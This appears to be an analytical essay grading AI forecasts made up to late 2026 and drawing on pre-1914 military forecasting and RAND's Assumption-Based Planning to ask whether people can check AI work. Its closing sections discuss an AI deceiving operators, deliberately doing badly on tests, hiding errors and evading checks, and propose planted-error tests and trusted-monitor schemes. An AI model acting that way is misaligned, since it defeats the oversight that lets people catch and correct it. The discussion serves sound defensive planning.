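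The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). Todd scored five formal forecasts that he had made on the LEAP panel since August 2025. Three of the results fell within the ranges he had given, and the other two were far above them.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
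|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most panellists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
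| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was even further off. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders overestimated it a little. His rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen.

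He gives two reasons for his errors. Scores had been rising faster since 2024, and he could not tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. If a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in one period, adding two points per period gives 12 per cent after four more, while continued doubling gives 64 per cent. Doubling has to stop before 100 per cent, but it was the better guide at low scores.

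The largest miss was in mathematics. The median estimate from more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was that AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof by its AI agents that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Each of these problems carries a million-dollar prize. Even under Fye and colleagues' 30 per cent rule, the survey estimate would count as correct only for dates between about 2045 and 2063. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted one, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

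Todd's "almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media, who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research tasks, but too high on a test of software repairs (88 per cent against 80.9). They were too low on cybersecurity (62 against 82), partly because many thought companies would not want to publish high scores on hacking. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were not typical of forecasters, but their forecasts show that some people could predict a year of benchmark results.

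Even this group badly underestimated revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only a small part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold. The shell planners of 1914 had made a similar mistake, since they knew what their guns could do but not how much armies would use them.

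### The tournament of 2022

Todd mostly reports each group's central estimate, which hides how much probability people gave to faster progress. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity can show that probability, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 169 superforecasters and experts for probabilities. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Four AI results surprised the forecasters, and the table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to them.

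| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so it is fairer to count the superforecasters' misses as one important error than as four separate ones. Multiplying their probabilities gives about a one in 32,000 chance of all four results, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

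The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate every new technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's members beat a formula that extended the current trend. The Institute notes that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which favours simple formulas. This may also explain why superforecasters have done badly on AI, although this is a guess. They earned their reputation on questions where it is usually right to expect little change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests on AI benchmarks that the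 researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin there too, and kept doing so in the second year, although machine-learning researchers had improved by then.

The Institute also found almost no link between accuracy on these short-term questions and beliefs about the chance of catastrophe by 2100. Short-term accuracy therefore gives little help in deciding whose long-term warnings to believe.

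### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group defines its milestones by what a company would choose to do. An "automated coder" exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

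| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

Both measurement and judgement contributed to the April change. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo now thought the length of task AI could handle was doubling every four months, rather than the five and a half he had assumed. He was also impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, the shorter task length alone brings the forecast date forward by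 a little over six months.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that the group's forecast dates had become only slightly earlier. Less than three months later they changed much more, mainly because of a report from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 per cent under even the group's most aggressive model.

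The size of that surprise depends on an uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. In multiplicative terms, four-fifths of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7, which matches the group's figure, but four-fifths of a 1.3-fold speed-up is only about 1.2. Outsiders cannot easily narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR explains in its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

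Lifland and colleagues then projected the date in several ways and got results from February 2027 to mid 2028. The agreement among these results offers limited reassurance, because much of the evidence comes from one company and most of the methods extend a recent trend. They say they could not confidently explain why their earlier model had been wrong.

Their new forecast is not yet due, and it applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The group is also calling for a pause, which gives it a reason to stress urgency. If a pause happened, nobody could check the forecast's accuracy.

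### "90 percent of the code"

Company leaders erred in the other direction. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code "in three to six months" and "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Fortune (2025) reported the remarks on 13 March, so his deadline for 90 per cent fell between June and September 2025.

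Anthropic's own figures are the most favourable test, since few companies use AI for programming as heavily. iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026) reports that Claude wrote under 10 per cent of the code the company added to its products in February 2025, and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), citing the company's prospectus for its stock-market listing, gives a figure of over 90 per cent for September 2026. Anthropic therefore seems to have reached 90 per cent about a year after the latest date Amodei gave. It took eighteen months, the upper limit of the range in Todd's rule of thumb.

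Fortune took Amodei's phrase "the code" to mean all the code anyone produced. On that reading the forecast was even further off, because one AI company's experience is weak evidence about banks or hospitals. Amodei said only that AI "may" write "essentially all" the code, so that forecast is hard to call wrong, but Anthropic's 80 per cent two months after the deadline suggests that it was also too early.

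Montoro notes that Anthropic does not explain in the prospectus what counts as a contribution. The company also reports that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90 per cent of that, each engineer would still have written more than 4.5 times as much code a day as they produced in 2024, which is hardly credible. Either Claude's share was nearer 98 per cent or the two figures are based on different measures.

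Other well-known forecasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website by AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The predictions it marked wrong include Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. The Ledger's results suggest that AI forecasts are hype, whereas Todd's suggest that they are too cautious. Todd's selection is fairer for judging forecasters in general, because he mostly uses panels whose members answered the same questions, while the Ledger collects the most publicized predictions.

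### Young workers

Todd and most of the panel expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. Forecasters who expected AI's abilities to improve much more slowly than they did were therefore right about its early effects on the economy. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's explanation that models become impressive as fast as optimists expect but useful only as fast as sceptics expect. The revenue figures are evidence against this explanation, since they suggest that customers found the models useful enough to pay for.

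If forecasts of job losses from AI are right, the losses would most likely appear first among young people in exposed occupations, where AI can do much of the work. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it could not detect a fall in total headcount.

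This kind of gap does not measure how many jobs have been lost. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten move out of the exposed group into the other. There are now 90 in exposed jobs and 110 elsewhere, a gap of 18 per cent, although total employment has not changed. Those who moved may have worse jobs. The true result could lie anywhere between no job losses and the loss of nearly one in five exposed jobs.

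AI may not be the whole cause either. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, interest rates were rising steeply and many companies had begun to cut back on hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). The French comparison between occupations partly accounts for interest rates, because higher rates should affect both more and less exposed jobs. But they may not affect both equally, since software companies, which have many exposed jobs, depend heavily on borrowed or invested money.

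Amodei made the boldest forecast about jobs. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, the host reminded him that he had said AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He had given it one to five years, so the forecast runs until 2030. A 19 per cent gap in the most exposed occupations is in the direction he predicted, but it is far smaller than half and covers a narrower group. It fits both his forecast and much milder ones.

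### Forecasts that cannot be marked yet

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, a forecast that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines sceptically. AI's record in mathematics gives the forecast some support, but the forecast also covered biology and engineering. Whoever judges it will have to decide how many disciplines count as "most".

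Other questions may never have a clear answer. One tournament question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that human-level general AI exists, so the scoring will depend on one person's opinion. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, but the question lapsed when OpenAI dropped that category from its safety framework in April 2025.

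| Part | Forecast | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | FrontierMath at 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September | Right in direction, too slow |
| Capability | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 (AI researchers' median) | OpenAI's agents did so in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof | Wrong, far too slow |
| Capability | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 (Amodei) | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 | Right in direction, too fast |
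| Capability | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (AI Futures Project) | | Not yet due |
| Quantity | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earn at a rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025 (survey median) | $30.4 billion | Right in direction, too slow |
| Consequence | No large effect on output or employment by late 2026 (Todd, most panellists) | None so far | Right |
| Consequence | 2% of Americans name technology as the country's main problem by the end of 2025 (survey median) | About 0.6% | Right in direction, too fast |
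| Consequence | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go by 2030 (Amodei) | A gap among young workers in exposed jobs | Not yet due |

When forecasts of AI's capabilities and of quantities were wrong, they were mostly too slow, and the exceptions came mainly from people selling AI. The few forecasts of AI's consequences that can be checked so far have erred in both directions. Survey respondents expected more public alarm than there was, but they gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did within the year.

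The survey for 2025 had eleven questions: five on benchmarks, four on OpenAI's risk ratings, one on revenue and one on public concern. It therefore collected no forecasts about the hiring of young people, unsolved mathematics or how much AI was speeding up research inside the companies. The last of these did more than any benchmark to move the AI Futures Project's dates in November 2026.

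## How far the years before 1914 are a guide to transformative AI

Most of the AI forecasts that can be checked so far concern test scores, revenue and early effects on jobs. There is much less evidence for judging forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some writers on AI and war therefore use the years before 1914 as a guide.

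When Lieutenant General Michael Groen ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a moderator asked what worried him, and he began with 1914, Breaking Defense reports. He said great powers had gone to war after decades of relative peace with technology they did not really understand, and had sent men with bayonets and lances against machine guns. He feared that armies would now make a similar mistake by relying on traditional methods of command and planning.

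The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Before 1914, experts knew the new weapons but misjudged how many they would need and what the weapons would do to war.
2. People today can see what AI does, but have little experience of its effects on a large scale.
3. So people today are likely to misjudge AI in similar ways.

Groen's version is unfair to the soldiers of 1914, who understood the machine gun quite well. They went wrong by buying only two guns per battalion, storing too few shells and expecting that capturing a trench would lead to victory. This is more worrying for AI than Groen's version, because it means people can study a technology closely and still misjudge quantities and consequences. AI forecasters have already made one such error by badly underestimating how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

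### Electricity as a better comparison

Electricity, which armies adopted in the same period as machine guns and tanks, may be a better comparison for AI than those weapons are. Ding and Dafoe (2023) make this comparison in *Engines of power*. They class AI and electricity as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread into many uses and need changes in other technologies to reach their full effect. The submarine was not a general-purpose technology, because it had few uses outside war.

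Forecasters of the time expected electricity to produce terrible weapons. In 1911 the magazine *Technical World* described a war of 1950 in which invisible currents blew up ammunition stores and guns were as obsolete as the bow and arrow. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, telephones, wireless and electrically fired guns. Electricity also raised the output of the factories that supplied them.

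These changes were slow. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. American industry did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions.

The benefits of electricity were also uneven. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines, which a small group of specialists could build and run. But it had no leading electrical company of its own and too few trained electricians. One of its two armies at Tannenberg had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. Ding and Dafoe therefore expect AI to favour armies that can draw on a large civilian AI industry, whereas other scholars expect AI to spread quickly and narrow the gaps between countries.

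They also expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support than in autonomous weapons. This forecast has held up well so far. In The Guardian's *Iran war heralds era of AI-powered bombing quicker than ‘speed of thought’* (2026), Prerana Joshi of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, says armed forces are adopting AI in logistics, training, decision management and maintenance.

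Ding and Dafoe's forecast of timing is weaker. They date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s and suggest that, on electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. But the estimate depends on which years one counts. They also say that electricity spread across a wide range of military uses only during the Second World War, some 75 years after the dynamo of 1866. A 75-year wait would put the date for AI in the late 2080s.

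Both dates look too late for the leading countries, since AI is spreading through the civilian economy much faster than electricity did. Other armies may wait longer. In The i Paper's *How the UK will fight wars in the age of ‘killer robots’* (2026), Joshi's colleague Noah Sylvia says that some of Britain's essential military programs are decades old and do not connect to one another, so the defence ministry has to modernise them before it can "add the AI on top". Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that they studied a single case and that, unlike electricity, some AI systems can act on their own.

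### What the critics get right

The First World War is also a single case, and historians study its forecasts partly because the war surprised so many people. The surviving quotations, such as Foch's doubtful remark about aeroplanes, tend to be the embarrassing ones. Writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons face a similar problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of their work, cites a warning by Zaidi and Dafoe about reasoning from one example and a biased record. It also notes that a comparison can offer cautionary lessons even if the two technologies differ in many ways. The years before 1914 offer such lessons by showing how well-informed people went wrong, but they cannot show how often that happens.

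Military revolutions on the scale of 1914–18 may be rare. The Strategy Bridge's *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* treats that war as one that made almost all earlier doctrine for large operations obsolete, and asks whether later technologies have usually transformed war or only disrupted it for a time. If most have only disrupted it, 1914 is a poor guide to the average new weapon, though it could still be a good guide to an unusually powerful one.

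Later forecasts suggest whether the pattern is general. Alexander Kott, who led the study of 81 forecasts for 2020, argues in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (War on the Rocks) that the future of military technology is not a random mystery. He concedes that even Vannevar Bush, a founder of the American science establishment, predicted in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years. Zenko writes in *Predicting Future War* that it is impossible to predict how future wars will be fought, and he calls the results of recent American efforts "dismal".

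Kott and Perconti scored forecasts on whether the weapons existed, while Zenko was judging forecasts of who would fight, where and how. Their verdicts suggest that forecasters since 1914 have still been better at predicting weapons than consequences. The evidence is thin, because it compares Kott and Perconti's score of 76 per cent with Zenko's judgement of "dismal".

The air-power writers count against the view that 1914 shows people underestimate new technology. *Douhet and the Singularity*, a post by the historian Brett Holman on Airminded, compares them with people who expect AI to bring a "singularity", a point after which technological change makes society unrecognisable. Giulio Douhet, an Italian theorist of bombing, held that war had changed so completely that its history was no guide. Holman complains that such writers dismissed the past but had nothing else to reason from.

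One of his examples is Frank Morison, who calculated in 1937 that bombers flying at 250 miles an hour would reach London's suburbs 12 minutes after someone sighted them at Beachy Head on the south coast. His arithmetic was right, since the distance is about 50 miles. But he projected progress in bombers without allowing for progress in air defence, and within a couple of years Beachy Head had a radar station that could detect approaching aircraft much sooner.

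Holman says that believers in the singularity are just as likely to be right as the air prophets were. That conclusion is hasty, because his quotations date from 1917 and 1937, and recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. Still, the comparison shows that large forecasting errors can go in either direction. Before 1914 military staffs underestimated how many shells they would need, and after 1918 the British Air Staff overestimated deaths from bombing. Someone who raises every estimate to avoid the first error may end up making the second.

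Another objection is that weapons could not help design their successors, whereas METR thinks AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This difference is real, and it makes the years before 1914 too comforting a guide. When Moltke warned in April 1914 that shells would run out, the War Ministry agreed to raise production from the 1915 budget. Kokotajlo assumes that the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months. At that rate, if a plan has to wait a year for funding, AI will by then be able to handle tasks eight times as long.

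Another difference is that millions of people use AI every day and notice its mistakes, whereas the armies of 1914 had gone years without fighting a comparable enemy. This frequent testing should make forecasts of what AI can do more accurate, although it did not prevent the large errors about mathematics. It helps less with forecasting the consequences of using AI. Armies could test their rifles every day in peacetime, but not what would happen when two whole armies used them against each other. Similarly, no one can routinely test how a crisis would unfold if rival governments all relied on AI for advice.

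Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the military comparison altogether. He expects AI that exceeds human abilities in every relevant field within a decade or less. Even a nuclear bomb does only what its makers designed it to do, he argues, but such an AI could change its own purposes and deceive its operators. It might defeat a society by destroying people's shared sense of what is real, so that they never knew they had lost. He concludes that strategists need a new theory of war because existing ones cannot account for such an AI.

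His practical advice is more conventional than his theory. He wants export controls on chips, better security at AI companies and a lead over China of a year or two, and he compares the move to general AI with the move from atomic to hydrogen bombs. Past experience of arms races is relevant to all of these. The argument from 1914 also concerns the people who forecast, buy and plan, and they are still human. His point about deception is harder to answer. A capable AI might deliberately do badly on a test, whereas the strength of the Russian trenches was not deliberately hidden from the observers in Manchuria. Any method of watching for warning signs has to allow for this.

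### Assumption-Based Planning

If forecasts of consequences are unreliable, planners need a method that does not depend on one forecast. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe one that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for the US Army. Military planners had usually extended present trends into a single most likely future. The RAND method starts from a plan that already exists and has five steps:

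1. **List the important assumptions.** An assumption is a claim about the future that the plan relies on. It is important if the plan would have to change significantly were the claim false.
2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** These are the assumptions that some plausible event could break within the period the plan covers.
3. **Define signposts.** A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows that an assumption is becoming more or less safe.
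4. **Define shaping actions.** These try to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better.
5. **Define hedging actions.** These prepare for the assumption's failure.

Dewar explains the last two steps in a later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, using the example of a plan for dinner at a restaurant. If your car is unreliable, having it repaired is a shaping action. Asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action, because it helps only if the repair fails. Dewar calls the most important assumptions "load-bearing", since the plan fails if they are wrong.

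For the second step, the RAND team asked 16 colleagues to imagine having had no news of the world for 30 years. Each could ask only ten yes-or-no questions to judge whether the army's concept of operations was still suitable. Their questions showed which changes they thought could upset the plan. The team advises against dropping possibilities early because they seem unlikely. Its example is the end of the Soviet threat in Europe, which planners could easily have struck off a list.

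Dewar and colleagues say the method is "not a panacea" and that nobody can prove quickly that it works. They judge it by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test, since general staffs found their manoeuvres useful too. Dewar's own example of success is mixed. In late 2000 his team noticed that a manufacturer's plans assumed the economic boom would continue, and the head of planning agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had done much to prepare.

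Echevarria, who considered how the method would have worked before 1914, gives four warnings. In a time of rapid change, the signposts may contradict one another or be almost invisible. People are bad at spotting their own assumptions. Shaping and hedging actions compete for the same money, so taking one may prevent the other. Hedging may also slow an army's adoption of new technology when that technology is changing faster than the army can decide.

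### A plan of 1907

Echevarria writes that by 1907 the problem of crossing the deadly zone had become a general crisis. Suppose a staff officer that year had applied the method to his army's plan of attack, looking ten years ahead.

Echevarria finds three assumptions in the thinking of the time. Armies openly stated that the deadly zone had grown and that well-directed fire could get troops across it. They did not state the third, that an army had to cross the zone to win decisively. The officer should also have found a fourth, that an army that crossed it could go on to win before the defender's reserves arrived. The plan depended on this assumption, but hardly anyone examined it.

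He could then have asked ten questions about the world of 1917, such as whether the enemy would have an open flank, whether his own army's guns would still have shells, and whether anyone would have taken a second line of trenches. Any of these could plausibly have had a bad answer, since the fighting in Manchuria had raised them all. The table gives some signposts he could have set.

| What to watch | Threshold | Evidence before the war |
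|---|---|---|
| Frontal attacks on trenches, where the attacker cannot threaten a flank | Fewer than half succeed within a day | Crossed: of the attempts at Nanshan, Port Arthur in August, the Shaho heights and 203 Metre Hill, only the Shaho attack clearly passed |
| Shell stocks | They would last less than a month at the highest daily rate seen in battle | Crossed: Germany's 676 rounds a gun in 1909 would have lasted about three days at the rate reported from the Shaho |
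| Machine guns in other armies | A great power adopts more than two a battalion as its standard | Not crossed |
| What happens after the first trench falls | The defender usually seals the gap within a day | Unclear: the Russians seldom counter-attacked |

Two of the four signposts would have given a warning, which qualifies Echevarria's view that the wars before 1914 gave no clear warning. But the signposts are easy to choose in hindsight. An officer who had asked only whether the attacking side won would have found that Japan did, and felt reassured. Four attacks are also a small sample, and Balck could have added smaller actions that went better. The main benefit of a threshold is that the officer must set it beforehand, which Balck had not done when he explained away Colenso.

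To shape events, the army could have bought more howitzers and shells, and trained infantry and gunners together. It could also have built trenches like those in Manchuria, put dummies in them, and fired at them to count the shells needed to wreck them. This trial would not have measured fire superiority, because dummies can't show how fire frightens soldiers, but it would have produced the first numbers for the theory.

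To hedge, the officer had to imagine that the attack had failed and both armies were stuck. He would then have wanted private factories with the machinery to make shells, and some way to carry an attack past the first trench. Echevarria's warning about money applies to the factories, because idle machinery is expensive. It hardly applies to getting past the trench, since a mock-up of Levavasseur's armoured gun would have cost very little.

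Listing assumptions would have helped Germany less. Its commanders already doubted that they could win quickly, and if Förster is right, they had reasons not to say so. They could have left those doubts off the list to protect the plan.

### Whether people can check AI's work

The same steps apply to a common plan today, in which AI does the work and a person approves it. The plan depends on people being able to check the work well enough to catch serious errors. An article in War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that American defence policy on "keeping a human in the loop" rests on the dangerous assumption that human intuition is superior. The article is about lethal and other high-stakes decisions, but companies that use AI to write software also depend on human checking.

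The assumption could fail in several ways, most simply because there is too much code to read. Anthropic says that each of its engineers now contributes more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading new code in 2024 would now need more than 45 hours a day to read it all at the same speed. Even if the figure is inflated, people cannot be reading everything as carefully as before.

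The work may also become too hard for the reviewer to follow, except where a computer can check it, as with some mathematical proofs. Habit is another danger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares future US Army officers with members of the public of similar age and education, discusses both automation bias, which is trusting a machine's answers too much, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting them too soon. It notes that few researchers have studied how automation bias affects soldiers' behaviour. Finally, the AI might hide its errors.

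An obvious signpost is how often reviewers reject the AI's work, but a falling rate could mean either that the AI has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. Balck found a lull in the defenders' fire similarly hard to interpret.

A better signpost is the share of planted errors that reviewers find. Someone outside the review team puts known serious mistakes into a random sample of the work and counts how many the reviewers catch. The organisation might decide in advance that the assumption is in danger if they catch fewer than 90 per cent. The sample has to be large. If reviewers catch 45 errors out of 50, their true rate could easily be anywhere from about 79 to 96 per cent, while 360 out of 400 narrows the range to about 87 to 93. If rejections fall while reviewers still catch the planted errors, the AI has probably improved, but if reviewers also catch fewer planted errors, they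 have probably stopped checking properly.

This test is limited because people can plant only the kinds of error they can think of. Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine, meaning that nobody is faking it. Planted errors measure the reviewers, so an AI that performs well only when it suspects a test cannot easily fake the result. But it could still make subtler errors than the planted ones. The organisation should therefore also count serious faults found after someone has approved the work, although this signpost gives a late warning.

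Some shaping actions are straightforward, such as limiting how much work each reviewer must approve or asking for work in a form that computers can test. Zweibelson reports a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI strategy, to use weaker but trusted AI systems to guard against stronger, untrusted ones. This would help with the volume of work to review, but the plan would then also depend on the weaker systems being able to recognise the stronger ones' errors. The organisation would have to test the AI checkers with planted errors too.

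Hedging means assuming that checking has already failed without anyone noticing. An organisation that hedges should keep older versions of its systems and release changes in stages, so that it can undo what the AI has done. It should also give staff regular practice at the most important work so that they can still do it themselves. For a few irreversible decisions, such as launching an attack, it might rule out relying on AI at all until it has a better test.

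These hedges take time, and competitors may not adopt them. Zweibelson cites Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill, who argue that once one side uses AI to make decisions faster, the other comes under pressure to do the same. An army that keeps slow human checks could lose to one that does not, if the faster army's AI is reliable enough. Rivals could reduce this pressure by agreeing on which decisions to keep slow. Without an agreement, each has to decide how much speed to give up. Kott and Perconti propose continuous forecasting and assessment of military technology, which would help each side revise that choice as evidence came in.
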